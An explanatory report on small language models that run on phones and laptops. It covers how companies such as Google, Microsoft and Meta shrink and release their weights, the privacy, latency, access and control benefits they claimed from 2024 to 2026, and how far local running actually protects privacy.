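# On-device use as a reason for openly releasing small language models

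## What are on-device models, and what does releasing their weights mean?

A small language model is one that fits on a phone or laptop. Like larger models, it takes in text (newer ones also take images and sound) and predicts what text should follow, but it runs on the owner's hardware instead of a company's servers. Engineers call this on-device or edge deployment. Since early 2024, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each published small models, from about 1 billion to about 20 billion parameters, for anyone to download. A common argument for them is that a model on the device keeps personal data private, answers quickly and works without a network. The on-device rationale is the use of this argument to justify publishing the models openly. It involves two separate matters, where a model runs and who controls its weights, since a phone can run a model whose weights the phone's owner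 cannot freely use.

### Parameters and memory

A language model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. To run the model, a computer converts the prompt into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer by layer. Anyone who has the file of weights can therefore run the model, and can also change the weights by training it further, which is called fine-tuning.

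The parameter count largely determines how much memory a model needs. Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest models, has 1.23 billion parameters, according to the model card that Meta published with it. The original release stores each one in 16 bits, or two bytes:

1.23 billion × 2 bytes = 2.46 billion bytes, or about 2.5 GB

Meta lists the file at 2,358 MB. The small difference from 2.46 billion bytes is probably due to units, since that many bytes is 2,346 MB if a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes, as it often does in computing. Running the model takes more memory. Meta measured 3,185 MB in use on a OnePlus 12, an Android phone, because the software also has to hold intermediate results and a record of the conversation so far. That record grows with every token (a word or piece of a word) in the prompt and the reply, as Google warns in its documentation for its Gemma models. Three gigabytes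 is a lot for a phone that must share its memory among the operating system and every open app.

### Making a small model from a large one

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024), which announced the release, describes how the company made its small models from a larger one, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than training them from scratch.

The first step was pruning, in which Meta's engineers removed whole parts of the 8-billion-parameter network in a single pass and adjusted the size of the remaining weights, leaving networks of 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters. Pruning damages the network, and the second step, distillation, recovers some of the loss. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict the one token that actually came next in a text. In distillation, a larger model, called the teacher, reads the same text and scores every token that might come next, and the small model learns to reproduce those scores.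 It can thus learn that "sofa" was nearly as likely as "chair" where the text shows only "chair". The teachers were Llama 3.1 8B and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Meta reported that training took 370,000 hours of processor time for the 1B model and 460,000 for the 3B, plus another 86,000 to generate the teachers' scores.

After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so Meta put both models through several more rounds of training on example answers and on preferences between answers. Part of that work is safety tuning, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests. Its effect is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so every copy of the file includes it, and someone who retrains the weights can weaken or remove it. After this tuning, the 3B model scored 63.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared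 with 69.4 for the 8B model and 49.3 for the 1B model. The score fell by 6.0 points from 8B to 3B and by 14.1 points from 3B to 1B.

Quantization, which comes last, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 different values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software has to round. Meta's scheme divides the weights into groups of 32 and fits the 16 levels to the range of each group. At half a byte per weight, 1.23 billion parameters would take about 0.6 GB. The smallest file Meta published is 1,083 MB, which is 54% smaller than the original but well above 0.6 GB, because Meta used 4 bits only for the layers that do most of the multiplying. It kept 8 bits for the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, and for the final layer, which turns numbers back into a choice of token. Memory use on the phone fell from 3,185 to 1,921 MB, and replies came faster.

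Rounding also reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the method. Meta's *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) describes two methods. SpinQuant applies a mathematical rotation to the weights of a finished model so that fewer of them are extreme outliers, and then rounds them. The other, which Meta calls QLoRA, simulates the rounding during further training so that the model learns to compensate. Meta compared both methods with plain rounding on the 1B model.

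| Version of Llama 3.2 1B | File size | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Tool use (BFCL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 2,358 MB | 49.3 | 44.4 | 25.7 |
| Plain rounding | not released | 43.3 | 33.1 | 14.3 |
| SpinQuant | 1,083 MB | 47.3 | 40.6 | 15.9 |
| QLoRA | 1,127 MB | 49.0 | 46.5 | 23.7 |

QLoRA lowers scores on these tests very little, but it took about 1,300 hours of processor time and requires suitable training data. SpinQuant took 1.7 hours and doesn't need the original training data, so it is practical for outside developers who want to shrink a model they have fine-tuned. However, it lowers scores a lot on tool use, the ability to call other software correctly.

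### "Effective" and "active" parameters

The names of newer models make their size harder to tell. Google's Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters but 5.1 billion with embeddings included, according to Google DeepMind's model card. An embedding table has one row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. In the first Gemma 2B, the table had 256,128 rows of 2,048 numbers, or 524,550,144 parameters, about a fifth of the model. Gemma 4 E2B also gives each of its 35 layers its own small additional table. With a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, these tables add about 9 million rows, but the processor looks up only one row per layer for each token. The tables take up space but add little computation, so Google leaves them out of the effective count.

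The effective count is therefore a fair guide to the computation per token, but it understates the storage a model needs. Google estimates that E2B needs 11.4 GB at 16 bits, more than twice what 2.3 billion parameters would take, and 2.9 GB at 4 bits. A mobile version, with some layers at only 2 bits, needs 1.1 GB. Gemma 3n, released in 2025, also came in E2B and E4B sizes. These had 5 and 8 billion parameters in total and ran in as little as 2 and 3 GB, respectively, according to the Google announcement quoted in *Introducing Gemma 3n* by the software developer Willison.

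A model's "active" parameters are the ones it uses for each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them per token. Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B computes with about 4 billion parameters at a time, so it runs nearly as fast as a 4-billion-parameter model, but all 26 billion have to be in memory, which takes 14.4 GB even at 4 bits. In 2026, Apple avoided this requirement on its own devices with AFM 3 Core Advanced, which keeps its 20 billion parameters in flash storage, where there is far more room. The software chooses experts for each prompt, revises the choice from time to time during the reply, and loads only those experts into working memory, so 1 to 4 billion parameters are active at once.

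### Three ways to supply a model

The oldest way to offer a commercial chatbot is to run the model on the provider's servers. Users send prompts over the internet and receive answers, but they never have the weights. The provider can correct the model quickly or switch it off. It also sees the traffic, so it can filter prompts and answers, monitor use for signs of abuse, and ban accounts. These provider-side safeguards work only while the model runs on machines the provider controls.

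A company can instead ship the weights locked inside a product. Google's developer page *Gemini Nano* describes a small model that runs on Android phones under a system service called AICore. An app can ask AICore to summarize an article, proofread a message, describe an image or answer a free-form prompt, all without a network connection. AICore manages the weights, applies built-in safety filters, installs updates, and keeps no record of inputs or outputs. Google thus doesn't see what passes through the model, but it still controls which version runs and the software around it. Apple builds its two on-device models into its operating systems in much the same way.

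When a company releases a model's weights openly, anyone may download them, run the model on any machine with enough memory, study it, quantize it, fine-tune it for a new language or purpose, and pass on the result. After that, the company can influence how the model is used only by publishing better versions, giving advice and enforcing its licence. Open weights are not always open source. Google's *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) explains that an "open model" gives free access to the weights, but its terms of use may restrict what people do with them, which the accepted definition of open source does not allow. The first Gemma and Llama 3.2 both came with lists of prohibited uses, and Llama 3.2's licence also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Gemma 4 has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0.

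One set of weights can reach people by more than one of these routes. The Gemma 4 models that anyone can download are also the foundation for Gemini Nano 4, the next locked model for Android (Chou and Chang, 2026, *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview*).

Open release differs from the other two in that the company cannot take it back. If a serious flaw turns up, the provider can withdraw a server-hosted model within the hour or send out an update to a locked one. If the weights are public, the company can delete its download page, but every existing copy keeps working, even offline, and its holder can copy it again. Meta's licence requires users to delete Llama 3.2 if Meta terminates their rights for a breach, but nothing in the file enforces this, and Meta has no general way of knowing who still has a copy. *Gemma* (Mesnard, Hardin, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), Google's technical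 report on the first Gemma models, says that the release is irreversible and that Google cannot prevent malicious fine-tuning, whatever the terms of use.

Gemma models have been downloaded and modified so widely that a recall is hard to imagine. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) reported over 100 million downloads and more than 60,000 variants made by other people by March 2025. In April 2026, Google's launch post, *Gemma 4*, reported over 400 million downloads and more than 100,000 variants. Many of those downloads must be repeats by the same users or by automated systems, so there are fewer than 400 million separate holders. But each variant is a distinct modified model, and correcting the original does not change it.

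Developers who build on open weights can add their own protection, usually a guard model, which is a separate model that screens prompts and answers for harmful content. Meta released one for phones alongside Llama 3.2, made by pruning and quantizing Llama Guard 3 1B from 2,858 MB to 438 MB. Developers choose whether to run it, so someone who wants harmful output can leave it out.

Discussions of whether to publish weights usually focus on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds given what people can already do with existing models and tools. A model that gives some help with a harmful task may add little risk if a stronger one is already free to download.

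### The main releases

- 21 February 2024: Gemma (Google). 2 billion parameters, for ordinary processors and on-device use, and 7 billion, for graphics processors. Both can run on a laptop or desktop, according to the launch post, Google's *Gemma*.
- April 2024: Phi-3-mini (Microsoft). 3.8 billion parameters, for phones.
- 25 September 2024: Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (Meta). 1.23 and 3.21 billion parameters, for phones and other edge devices.
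- 12 March 2025: Gemma 3 (Google). 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, for hardware from smartphones to a single graphics processor, as SiliconANGLE (2025), in *Google introduces the Gemma 3 family of accessible lightweight models*, reported.
- 26 June 2025: Gemma 3n (Google). E2B and E4B, with 5 and 8 billion parameters in all, for phones and similar devices. Sanseviero and Ballantyne (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3n*, announced the full release, a month after a preview.
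- August 2025: gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI). About 21 billion parameters, for laptops and desktops with 16 GB of memory.
- 2 April 2026: Gemma 4 (Google). E2B and E4B, with 5.1 and 8 billion parameters in all, for phones and small devices, and models of 26 and 31 billion for personal computers with powerful graphics processors.
- 3 June 2026: Gemma 4 12B (Google). 12 billion parameters, for laptops with 16 GB of memory, according to the Japanese news site ケータイ Watch (2026), in *グーグル「Gemma 4 12B」発表、メモリー16GBで動作するAIモデル*.
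- 14 July 2026: a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the Tensor chip in Google's Pixel phones, which Bonggolto (2026), in *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*, described.

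## What benefits did the companies claim?

Google, Microsoft and Meta claimed that their small models had benefits for privacy, latency (how quickly answers arrive), access and control. Access concerns who can use a model at all, including people with no network, little money or only an ordinary laptop. Control concerns who decides how a model behaves, where it runs and what happens to the data.

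In 2024, Google mainly emphasized access when promoting its first small models, while Microsoft and Meta promised privacy and speed. Google began promising both in 2025. In 2026, the main benefits claimed were savings on cloud computing and control over the model.

### 2024: laptops, farms and phones

When Google launched the first Gemma models on 21 February 2024, it listed the hardware they could run on but said little about the benefits of running them there. The launch post, *Gemma*, says that support for laptops, desktops, phones and cloud servers allows for "broadly accessible AI capabilities", but it does not promise private data, fast answers or offline use. Google's model card, *Model Page*, credits the models' small size with "democratizing access to state of the art AI models". Much of the access offered in the launch post is to Google's own cloud, with $300 in credits for new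 customers and up to $500,000 in total for researchers. Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, described the release as a move to compete with Meta and with startups such as Mistral.

Microsoft gave fuller reasons two months later, when it launched Phi-3. In its feature article *Tiny but mighty*, Luis Vargas, a vice president for AI, said that by keeping data within the device users can "minimize latency and maximize privacy". Both benefits arise because the request isn't sent to the cloud. The devices Microsoft had in mind included car computers, PCs without Wi-Fi, factory sensors and remote cameras.

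The article's main example of access is a hypothetical farmer without cell service who photographs a leaf with signs of disease and immediately gets advice on treatment. This would require a small model that can read images, but Phi-3-mini, the only model Microsoft released that day, handled only text. Sonali Yadav, a product manager, added a privacy argument for regulated industries, which may want good results but also want to keep data on their own premises. Her argument is broader than on-device use because it also applies to models running on a company's own servers.

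Ece Kamar, who leads one of Microsoft's research labs, said that nobody was claiming small models would replace large ones. Her colleague Vargas expected complicated planning to need large models for some time.

In the launch post on its Azure cloud blog, Microsoft recommended small models for devices that are offline or short of computing power, for tasks that need a fast response, and for simple tasks on a tight budget. This list did not include privacy. According to the post, the Indian conglomerate ITC was using Phi-3 for an assistant in Krishi Mitra, an app that reached more than a million farmers. ITC's head of technology gave efficiency and accuracy as his goals and did not mention working offline.

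In its case for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on 25 September 2024, Meta named two major advantages of running the models locally. It said that prompts and responses "can feel instantaneous" and that an app is more private if it doesn't send messages and calendar entries to the cloud. Its example was an assistant that summarizes the last ten messages, picks out what needs doing and sends calendar invitations for follow-up meetings. In the same passage, Meta described privacy in which "data never leaves the device". But it also expected some apps to send queries to a larger model in the cloud when needed, and it counted the app's control over that choice as a benefit.

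Meta claimed less about access and did not mention offline use. It wanted to reach developers who lacked the computing power and expertise to build with its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters.

### 2025: Google takes up privacy

Microsoft's *Empowering innovation* (2025), which introduced its next small models, Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal, on 26 February, offers more new examples than new arguments. It repeats the Phi-3 launch post's claims about cost and latency, in places word for word. But Phi-4-multimodal handles speech and images as well as text, so the post also describes new possible uses, such as a phone that translates speech in real time, or a car assistant that reads road signs, watches for a drowsy driver and keeps working when the connection drops. The privacy claim comes from Masaya Nishimaki, a director of Headwaters, a Microsoft customer, who recommended local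 models for places with unstable networks and for "fields where confidentiality is paramount".

Microsoft also gave figures to support its claim that small models are cheap to customize. Three hours of fine-tuning on 16 data-centre processors raised Phi-4-multimodal's score for translating English speech into Indonesian from 17.4 to 35.5. Five hours on eight processors raised its score for answering questions about medical images from 47.6 to 56.7.

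Google still emphasized access when it released Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. Farabet and Warkentin wrote that the models "run fast, directly on devices", from phones to workstations, and called the release a step in "democratizing access to high-quality AI". They cited training in over 140 languages and a 27-billion-parameter model that needs only one graphics processor, while some competitors need up to 32. They made no privacy claim. In *Google announces its answer to DeepSeek*, Meyer (2025) presented the release as a response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models had attracted attention for performing well on relatively cheap equipment.

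In *Announcing Gemma 3n preview*, published on 20 May, Gonzalez and Shivanna (2025) listed "Privacy-First & Offline Ready" among the model's key capabilities. They wrote that running the model locally makes it possible to build features that respect users' privacy and work without an internet connection. The claim covered sound, images and video as well as text, so it included whatever an app picks up through a phone's microphone and camera.

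Google measured speed differently from Meta. Gonzalez and Shivanna reported that Gemma 3n starts responding about 1.5 times faster on a phone than Gemma 3 4B. Both models run locally, so the figure shows progress between local models but not whether a phone answers sooner than a server. For the full release in June, Sanseviero and Ballantyne reported that Gemma 3n processes a prompt twice as fast as Gemma 3 4B. They also announced a contest, with $150,000 in prizes, for socially useful products that use the model's ability to run offline.

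On 9 July 2025 Microsoft released Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, a model for mathematics and logic, and presented low latency as its main benefit. The announcement, *Reasoning reimagined*, suggested using it in mobile study aids and tutoring apps. Microsoft said that a new design reduced average latency by a factor of two to three and produced up to ten times as much text in a given time. Here too the comparison was with an earlier small model, and the latency charts show results from a data-centre processor, not a phone.

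In August 2025, Google released Gemma 3 270M, a model with only 270 million parameters. Lacombe and Kenealy (2025), in *Introducing Gemma 3 270M*, recommended it for narrow tasks in large volumes, such as sorting text or extracting names from it, and for products where "every millisecond and micro-cent" counts. They said an app could also use it to handle sensitive information "without ever sending data to the cloud". They also promoted its low energy use, reporting that in Google's internal tests on a Pixel 9 Pro phone, 25 conversations with the 4-bit version used 0.75% of the battery. They added that the model was not meant for complex conversations.

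By the end of the year Microsoft had extended the privacy claim from what people type to what is on their screens. Its Fara-7B is an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. It looks at screenshots of web pages, then clicks, scrolls and types to fill in forms or book travel. In *Fara-7B*, Microsoft promised "reduced latency and improved privacy, as user data remains local". SiliconANGLE (2025), covering the release on 24 November, contrasted the model with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, which works only online and collects large amounts of data from users' PCs.

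Yash Lara, a product manager at Microsoft Research, called the benefit "pixel sovereignty". TechRepublic's *Microsoft's New 'Fara-7B' AI Agent Runs Locally on Your PC* quoted him as saying that local processing helps organizations comply with HIPAA and GLBA, US laws that protect health and financial data. In its announcement, however, Microsoft described Fara-7B as experimental and advised users to avoid sensitive data and high-risk domains.

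### 2026: cloud bills and sovereignty

Google's claims became stronger with Gemma 4. On 2 April 2026, Google wrote that the E2B and E4B models run "completely offline with near-zero latency" on phones and on small, cheap computers such as the Raspberry Pi. This is a claim about the actual delay, whereas Meta had said only that answers can feel instantaneous. Google's launch post includes no measurement of the delay. Google repeated the wording on the product page and said that the larger Gemma 4 models could turn workstations into "local-first AI servers".

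In the launch post, Google also introduced an argument about control, presenting Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence as a foundation for "digital sovereignty" and for "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models". Digital sovereignty usually means that a country or organization does not depend on outsiders for its computing, and Google named "sovereign organizations" among its intended customers. Google did not mention privacy in the post and discussed people's data only as something the user controls.

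Microsoft concentrated on cost. Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), published on 2 June, introduced the company's Aion 1.0 models under the slogan "unmetered intelligence". Cloud providers usually charge by the token, so an agent that works continuously can run up a large bill. Microsoft argued that large cloud models should handle the hardest problems and that everything else should run locally, "without cloud dependency or per-token cost". It used the same argument to promote hardware, including a Surface computer with 128 GB of memory that it said would spare developers "unpredictable cloud costs".

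Microsoft said it would publish the weights of Aion 1.0 Instruct in July. That model is for everyday tasks such as summarizing and rewriting. Microsoft announced the other Aion model, the 14-billion-parameter Aion 1.0 Plan, as part of Windows instead. Plan reasons and uses tools.

In a post about its Edge browser on the same day, Microsoft (2026) said it wanted a smaller model than Phi-4-mini, which Edge had used for a year, because Phi-4-mini's hardware requirements had limited the number of devices that could run it. The smaller model, Aion 1.0 Instruct, also works on devices with weaker graphics processors or none. Microsoft promised better privacy in the post too, but for separate translation and speech models built into the browser.

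A day later, Google released Gemma 4 12B for laptops. *Introducing Gemma 4 12B* attributes lower latency to the model's design. The model takes in images and sound without the separate networks that usually process them first, and it comes with small helper models that guess several tokens ahead. Google made the privacy claim in a companion post, *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop*, promising that "your data stays on your device" and that the model would remain responsive and cheap to run. Google also showed an app in which the model writes and runs code on the laptop to chart the user's files, and a dictation app that works fully offline.

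Google made its strongest privacy claim on 14 July 2026, when it announced a version of Gemma 4 E2B for the chip in its Pixel 10 phones. It wrote that data never leaves the device, "guaranteeing absolute offline privacy". A year earlier, Gonzalez and Shivanna had made the more careful claim that local execution enables private features, which leaves it to developers to make those features private. Google's demonstrations for the Pixel included transcribing lectures, helping mechanics identify faulty parts from photos, and chatting with the model "even at 30,000 feet".

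### How the emphasis moved

The table lists the main benefits each company claimed when it launched a model. A dash means the company did not stress that benefit.

| Date | Model | Privacy | Latency | Access | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Gemma 1 (Google) | – | – | Runs on laptops | Fine-tuning |
| Apr 2024 | Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | Data stays on device or premises | Fast responses | Offline and rural use, low cost | Cheaper fine-tuning |
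| Sep 2024 | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B (Meta) | "Data never leaves the device" | "Can feel instantaneous" | Developers with limited computing power | Customization, choice of what stays local |
| Feb 2025 | Phi-4-mini and Phi-4-multimodal (Microsoft) | In a customer's remark | Low latency | Offline use in cars, low cost | Cheaper fine-tuning |
| Mar 2025 | Gemma 3 (Google) | – | "Run fast" | Phones to workstations, many languages | Fine-tuning |
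| May–June 2025 | Gemma 3n (Google) | "Privacy-First" | Faster than Gemma 3 4B | "Offline Ready" | Fine-tuning |
| July 2025 | Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning (Microsoft) | – | Two to three times lower | Runs on limited hardware | – |
| Aug 2025 | Gemma 3 270M (Google) | No data sent to the cloud | Faster responses | Low cost and battery use | Quick fine-tuning |
| Nov 2025 | Fara-7B (Microsoft) | "User data remains local" | Reduced | Low cost per task | Easier experimentation |
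| Apr 2026 | Gemma 4 (Google) | As control over data | "Near-zero" | Offline use on phones | "Digital sovereignty" |
| June 2026 | Aion 1.0 (Microsoft) | – | Faster than the previous model | No cloud or per-token cost | – |
| June 2026 | Gemma 4 12B (Google) | "Your data stays on your device" | Reduced by design | Laptops with 16 GB | Fine-tuning |
| July 2026 | Gemma 4 E2B for Pixel (Google) | "Absolute offline privacy" | Instant chat | Offline use | – |

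Google's position on privacy changed the most, from no claim in February 2024 to a guarantee in July 2026. Microsoft and Meta made strong privacy claims from the start.

Low cost was also a claimed benefit from the start, but the explanation for it changed. In 2024 Microsoft said that Phi-3 was cheap because a small model needs less computation, which is true wherever it runs. In 2026 it said that Aion was cheap because it runs on the customer's own machine, where no provider charges by the token.

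Until 2026, the companies mostly described control as customization, meaning that developers could fine-tune a model on their own data or for their own language. Microsoft's undated product page *Phi open model family* goes a little further and recommends running the Phi models locally for "more control over the model and its environment". With Gemma 4, Google extended the idea to include independence from providers, which matters more to governments and large companies than to someone with a phone. The companies' examples of people without a network also changed, from a farmer living outside cell coverage (Microsoft, 2024) to a passenger on a plane (Google, 2026).

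### Local running, small size or openness

The companies usually described the benefits of on-device use alongside the open release but rarely joined the two into a single argument. When they explained the privacy and latency benefits, they mostly attributed them to running the model locally. Meta wrote that responses feel instantaneous because processing happens locally, and Lacombe and Kenealy based their privacy claim on Gemma 3 270M's ability to run entirely on the device. Microsoft claims both benefits for the same reason for Phi Silica, a model it builds into Windows. It also said that neither Aion model depends on the cloud, although it had promised to publish the weights of only one.

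Microsoft often attributed the benefits of on-device use to small size. It said Fara-7B is small enough to run on a device, which reduces latency and improves privacy. It also said Phi-3's small size directly lowers cost and latency, because a small model needs less computation. Those benefits would apply on a server too. Microsoft and Google attributed ease of customization mainly to small size rather than open weights, since a small model takes less time and money to fine-tune.

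The companies also claimed other benefits for openness. Meta argued that it gives more people access to AI, keeps power from being concentrated "in the hands of a small few", and spreads the technology more fairly and safely. These reasons apply equally to the 90-billion-parameter model in the same release, which is far too large for a phone. Microsoft hoped that publishing Fara-7B would "lower the barrier to experimenting" with agents that use computers. Microsoft had itself benefited from another company's openness, since it built Fara-7B on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had published.

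Google also used open releases to prepare developers for its closed models. Gonzalez and Shivanna presented Gemma 3n as an early chance to build on the design that Gemini Nano would later bring to Android and Chrome. Chou and Chang promised that code written for Gemma 4 would work automatically on phones with Gemini Nano 4.

Two pages come closer to presenting on-device use as a reason for open release. Microsoft says on its product page that it created the Phi family so that developers could run AI on a device without the cloud. It adds that the models are open source, but does not explain why on-device use requires this. In the Gemma 4 launch post, Google made the connection explicit by saying that the licence gives users control over their data, a benefit attributed on other pages to running models locally. However, Google was not writing only about phones and laptops, because it went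 on to say that the licence lets people deploy the models on their own premises or in the cloud.

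## How much privacy does a local model give?

Running a model locally keeps prompts and answers away from the company that made the model, but it does not control what other software on the device does with them. For example, Meta describes an on-device assistant that summarizes the user's last ten messages and sends a calendar invitation. The summary can stay on the phone, but the invitation has to leave it.

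### One request, step by step

The table lists who can read the text at each step of that request, for both an ordinary cloud service and a local model.

| Step | With a cloud model | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| The app collects the ten messages | The app | The app |
| The prompt goes to the model | The model's provider | Nobody outside the device |
| The model writes the summary | The provider | Nobody outside the device |
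| The summary comes back | The provider; eavesdroppers can guess at parts of it | Nobody outside the device |
| The app sends the invitation | The provider, the calendar service and the guests | The calendar service and the guests |
| Copies remain afterwards | Possibly the provider, the app and a backup service | Possibly the app and a backup service |

In the cloud version, the app encrypts the prompt before sending it, but the provider has to decrypt it because the model works on readable text. The provider can then store the prompt or, if its policies allow, let staff read it.

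Encryption hides the words from everyone else on the network, but not the size and timing of the data. Chatbots often send an answer piece by piece, so an eavesdropper can estimate the length of each token and guess at the text. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of responses this way and inferred the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) includes internet providers among the possible eavesdroppers. A local model produces no such traffic because it runs on the user's own device.

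When someone pastes the messages into a chatbot's website, the site may also contact advertisers. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) tested 20 web chatbots and found that they connected to domains belonging to 47 outside owners, though three of the chatbots (Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai) contacted no outside companies. Of the 178 pairings of a chatbot with an outside domain, 73 involved advertising. A connection alone does not show that the advertiser received the conversation.

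The invitation leaves the device in both versions. The model writes a structured instruction, called a tool call, and the app carries it out by contacting the calendar service. If the model copies a line from a private message into the meeting description, every guest can read it.

### What local running guarantees

When a model runs locally, its provider need not receive the prompt or the answer, but this does not guarantee that the text stays on the device. A file of weights cannot open a network connection, but the app that runs it can, and may send the text anywhere.

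In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested whether Ollama and LM Studio, two popular programs for running models on a computer, keep prompts on the device. They ran 205 Ollama sessions in an isolated network environment and saw no attempt to connect outside it. In the corresponding test, LM Studio sent no prompts out. These results apply to the versions and settings they tested. A cruder check is to switch off the network and see whether the model still answers, but this does not rule out an upload after the device reconnects.

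Keeping the request on the device also protects the people who wrote the ten messages, who never agreed to let an AI company read them. But it prevents the provider from noticing misuse.

### Apps that use the cloud as well

If an app sends some requests to a larger cloud model, as Meta expected apps to do with Llama 3.2, the user's privacy depends on how the app selects those requests and whether the user can see or change the selection.

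Apple's system works this way. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone to see which requests leave the device. In macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting ran locally, but summarizing a text, turning it into a list and drafting a reply to an email all used Apple's servers. Apple made the choice in the background and offered no setting to use only local models. So even a summary, the part of Meta's example that could stay on the device, may go to the cloud. Apple designed these servers to protect privacy, as described below, but they are not the user's own hardware.

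Dittmar and colleagues also write that all of a user's emails go to the servers once Apple's AI features are on. This is probably an overstatement, since they list the automatic previews in Mail as running locally.

Agents raise the same problem through the tools they use. Microsoft promised that user data stays local with Fara-7B, its model for operating web pages. But an agent that books a flight has to give the airline the traveller's name, so the promise can only cover the screenshots and the model's reasoning about them.

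### What stays on the device

Text that never leaves the device may still stay on it longer than the user expects. Ibrahim and colleagues put a random marker in each prompt and later searched the computer for it. In the LM Studio installation they tested, a setting called logSensitiveData was on by default, and the program wrote prompts to an unencrypted log file. The markers were still there days later. After the researchers turned the setting off and restarted the program, they found no new markers. Ollama left no prompts in the files they examined.

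Running a model locally does not stop prompts from leaving the computer through backups or telemetry. If an automatic backup service copies the folder that holds a log of prompts, it copies the prompts too, possibly to another company's servers. Telemetry, the usage data that an app sends to its developer, could also expose prompts if it included the text of requests.

The researchers also found 13 or 14 readable copies of each prompt in working memory after a model had answered, because the software copies the text several times while preparing it and doesn't erase the memory it releases. After 12 users took turns on the same running program, the researchers could recover text from 11 of them. Erasing some of the memory reduced the copies from 110 to 78 and barely affected speed, but the researchers could still recover text from 11 users. Once they shut the program down, they found no copies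 in the memory they could examine.

An attacker would need a program running under the same user account to read this memory. On a personal computer, such a program can often open the user's messages and documents anyway, so the leftover copies add risk mainly for text the user never saved. Phones generally separate apps more strictly. Anyone who can unlock either device can open the app and read whatever conversation history it keeps.

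### Local servers that strangers can reach

Some people run a model on one computer and use it from another device, such as a phone connected to a desktop at home. The program running the model must then accept requests over a network, and a wrong setting can expose it to the whole internet. Ollama has no built-in password, but by default it accepts requests only from its own machine. Many tutorials on remote access tell users to remove this restriction, and a standard way of installing Ollama with Docker, a system for packaging software, also removes it.

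For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the public internet's IPv4 addresses daily, with a few gaps, from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 addresses that responded as Ollama servers, including 16,059 on the last day. About 26% appeared on only one day, and 10% appeared on 90 days or more. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Ibrahim and colleagues, using a different method from Xu and colleagues, counted 32,723 on 4 July 2026. That is about twice as many as Xu and colleagues found on their last day, but because the methods differ, the difference may not reflect growth.

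Few of these servers are likely to be phones, and it is unclear how many are personal computers. Xu and colleagues found a network name for 43% of the addresses. Of those, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 15% were home internet connections. SentinelLABS placed 56% of its servers on fixed telecom networks, which include home connections, but in a different grouping of the same data, only 32% were on telecom and residential networks. The scans are therefore better evidence about people who host their own models than about people who use an app on a phone.

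A stranger who reaches an exposed server can use its model and download or delete other models, but does not automatically see what the owner has typed. The danger to privacy is greater if the model has access to private files. Nearly half of the servers in SentinelLABS's data offered tool calling, and some appeared to be set up to search documents. SentinelLABS warned that a stranger could simply ask such a system to summarize a company's plans or reveal the passwords in its code.

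Software flaws can expose conversations directly. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes one that the security company Cyera disclosed in May 2026. An attacker could use three requests and no password to read parts of an Ollama server's memory, including other users' conversations. Ollama had released a fix in February, but many owners probably did not install it. When Xu and colleagues tracked five earlier flaws, at most 2.9% of the addresses running vulnerable versions later upgraded.

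Requiring a password does not always keep users of a shared server out of each other's conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues found a flaw in llama.cpp, an engine that many local AI programs use to run models. If the server's owner had turned on conversation saving, a user with a valid key could load another user's conversation, and this worked in all 200 trials. When asked to continue the conversation, the model revealed a planted secret 126 times. Gemma 4 E4B revealed it in all 50 of its trials and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus in only one, but the wrong user had loaded the conversation in every case. Someone who runs a model alone on a phone does not face this risk.

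### The people in the training data

Running a model locally protects the privacy of the user and the people the user writes about, but not of people whose words or personal details were in the training data. A model can memorize passages from that data and reproduce them later. Every copy of the weights contains whatever the model has memorized, including copies the company can no longer correct.

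*Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on Google's second generation of open models, describes a test of how much the models memorized from their training data. The researchers drew a uniform sample from that data, gave the model 50 tokens from a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. They counted both exact matches and approximate ones, which could differ by up to 10%. The rate of exact memorization was below 0.1%, lower than for earlier models of similar size. Approximate matches were more common but still rare. The models memorized more from code, Wikipedia-style pages and scientific text than from other sources.

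The researchers then ran the memorized text through a tool that detects personal data, such as phone and account numbers, and classifies it by severity. They found no high-severity data. Lower-severity data appeared in 0.00026% of the memorized text. Google considers this an overestimate because the tool doesn't use context and can flag harmless numbers as personal data.

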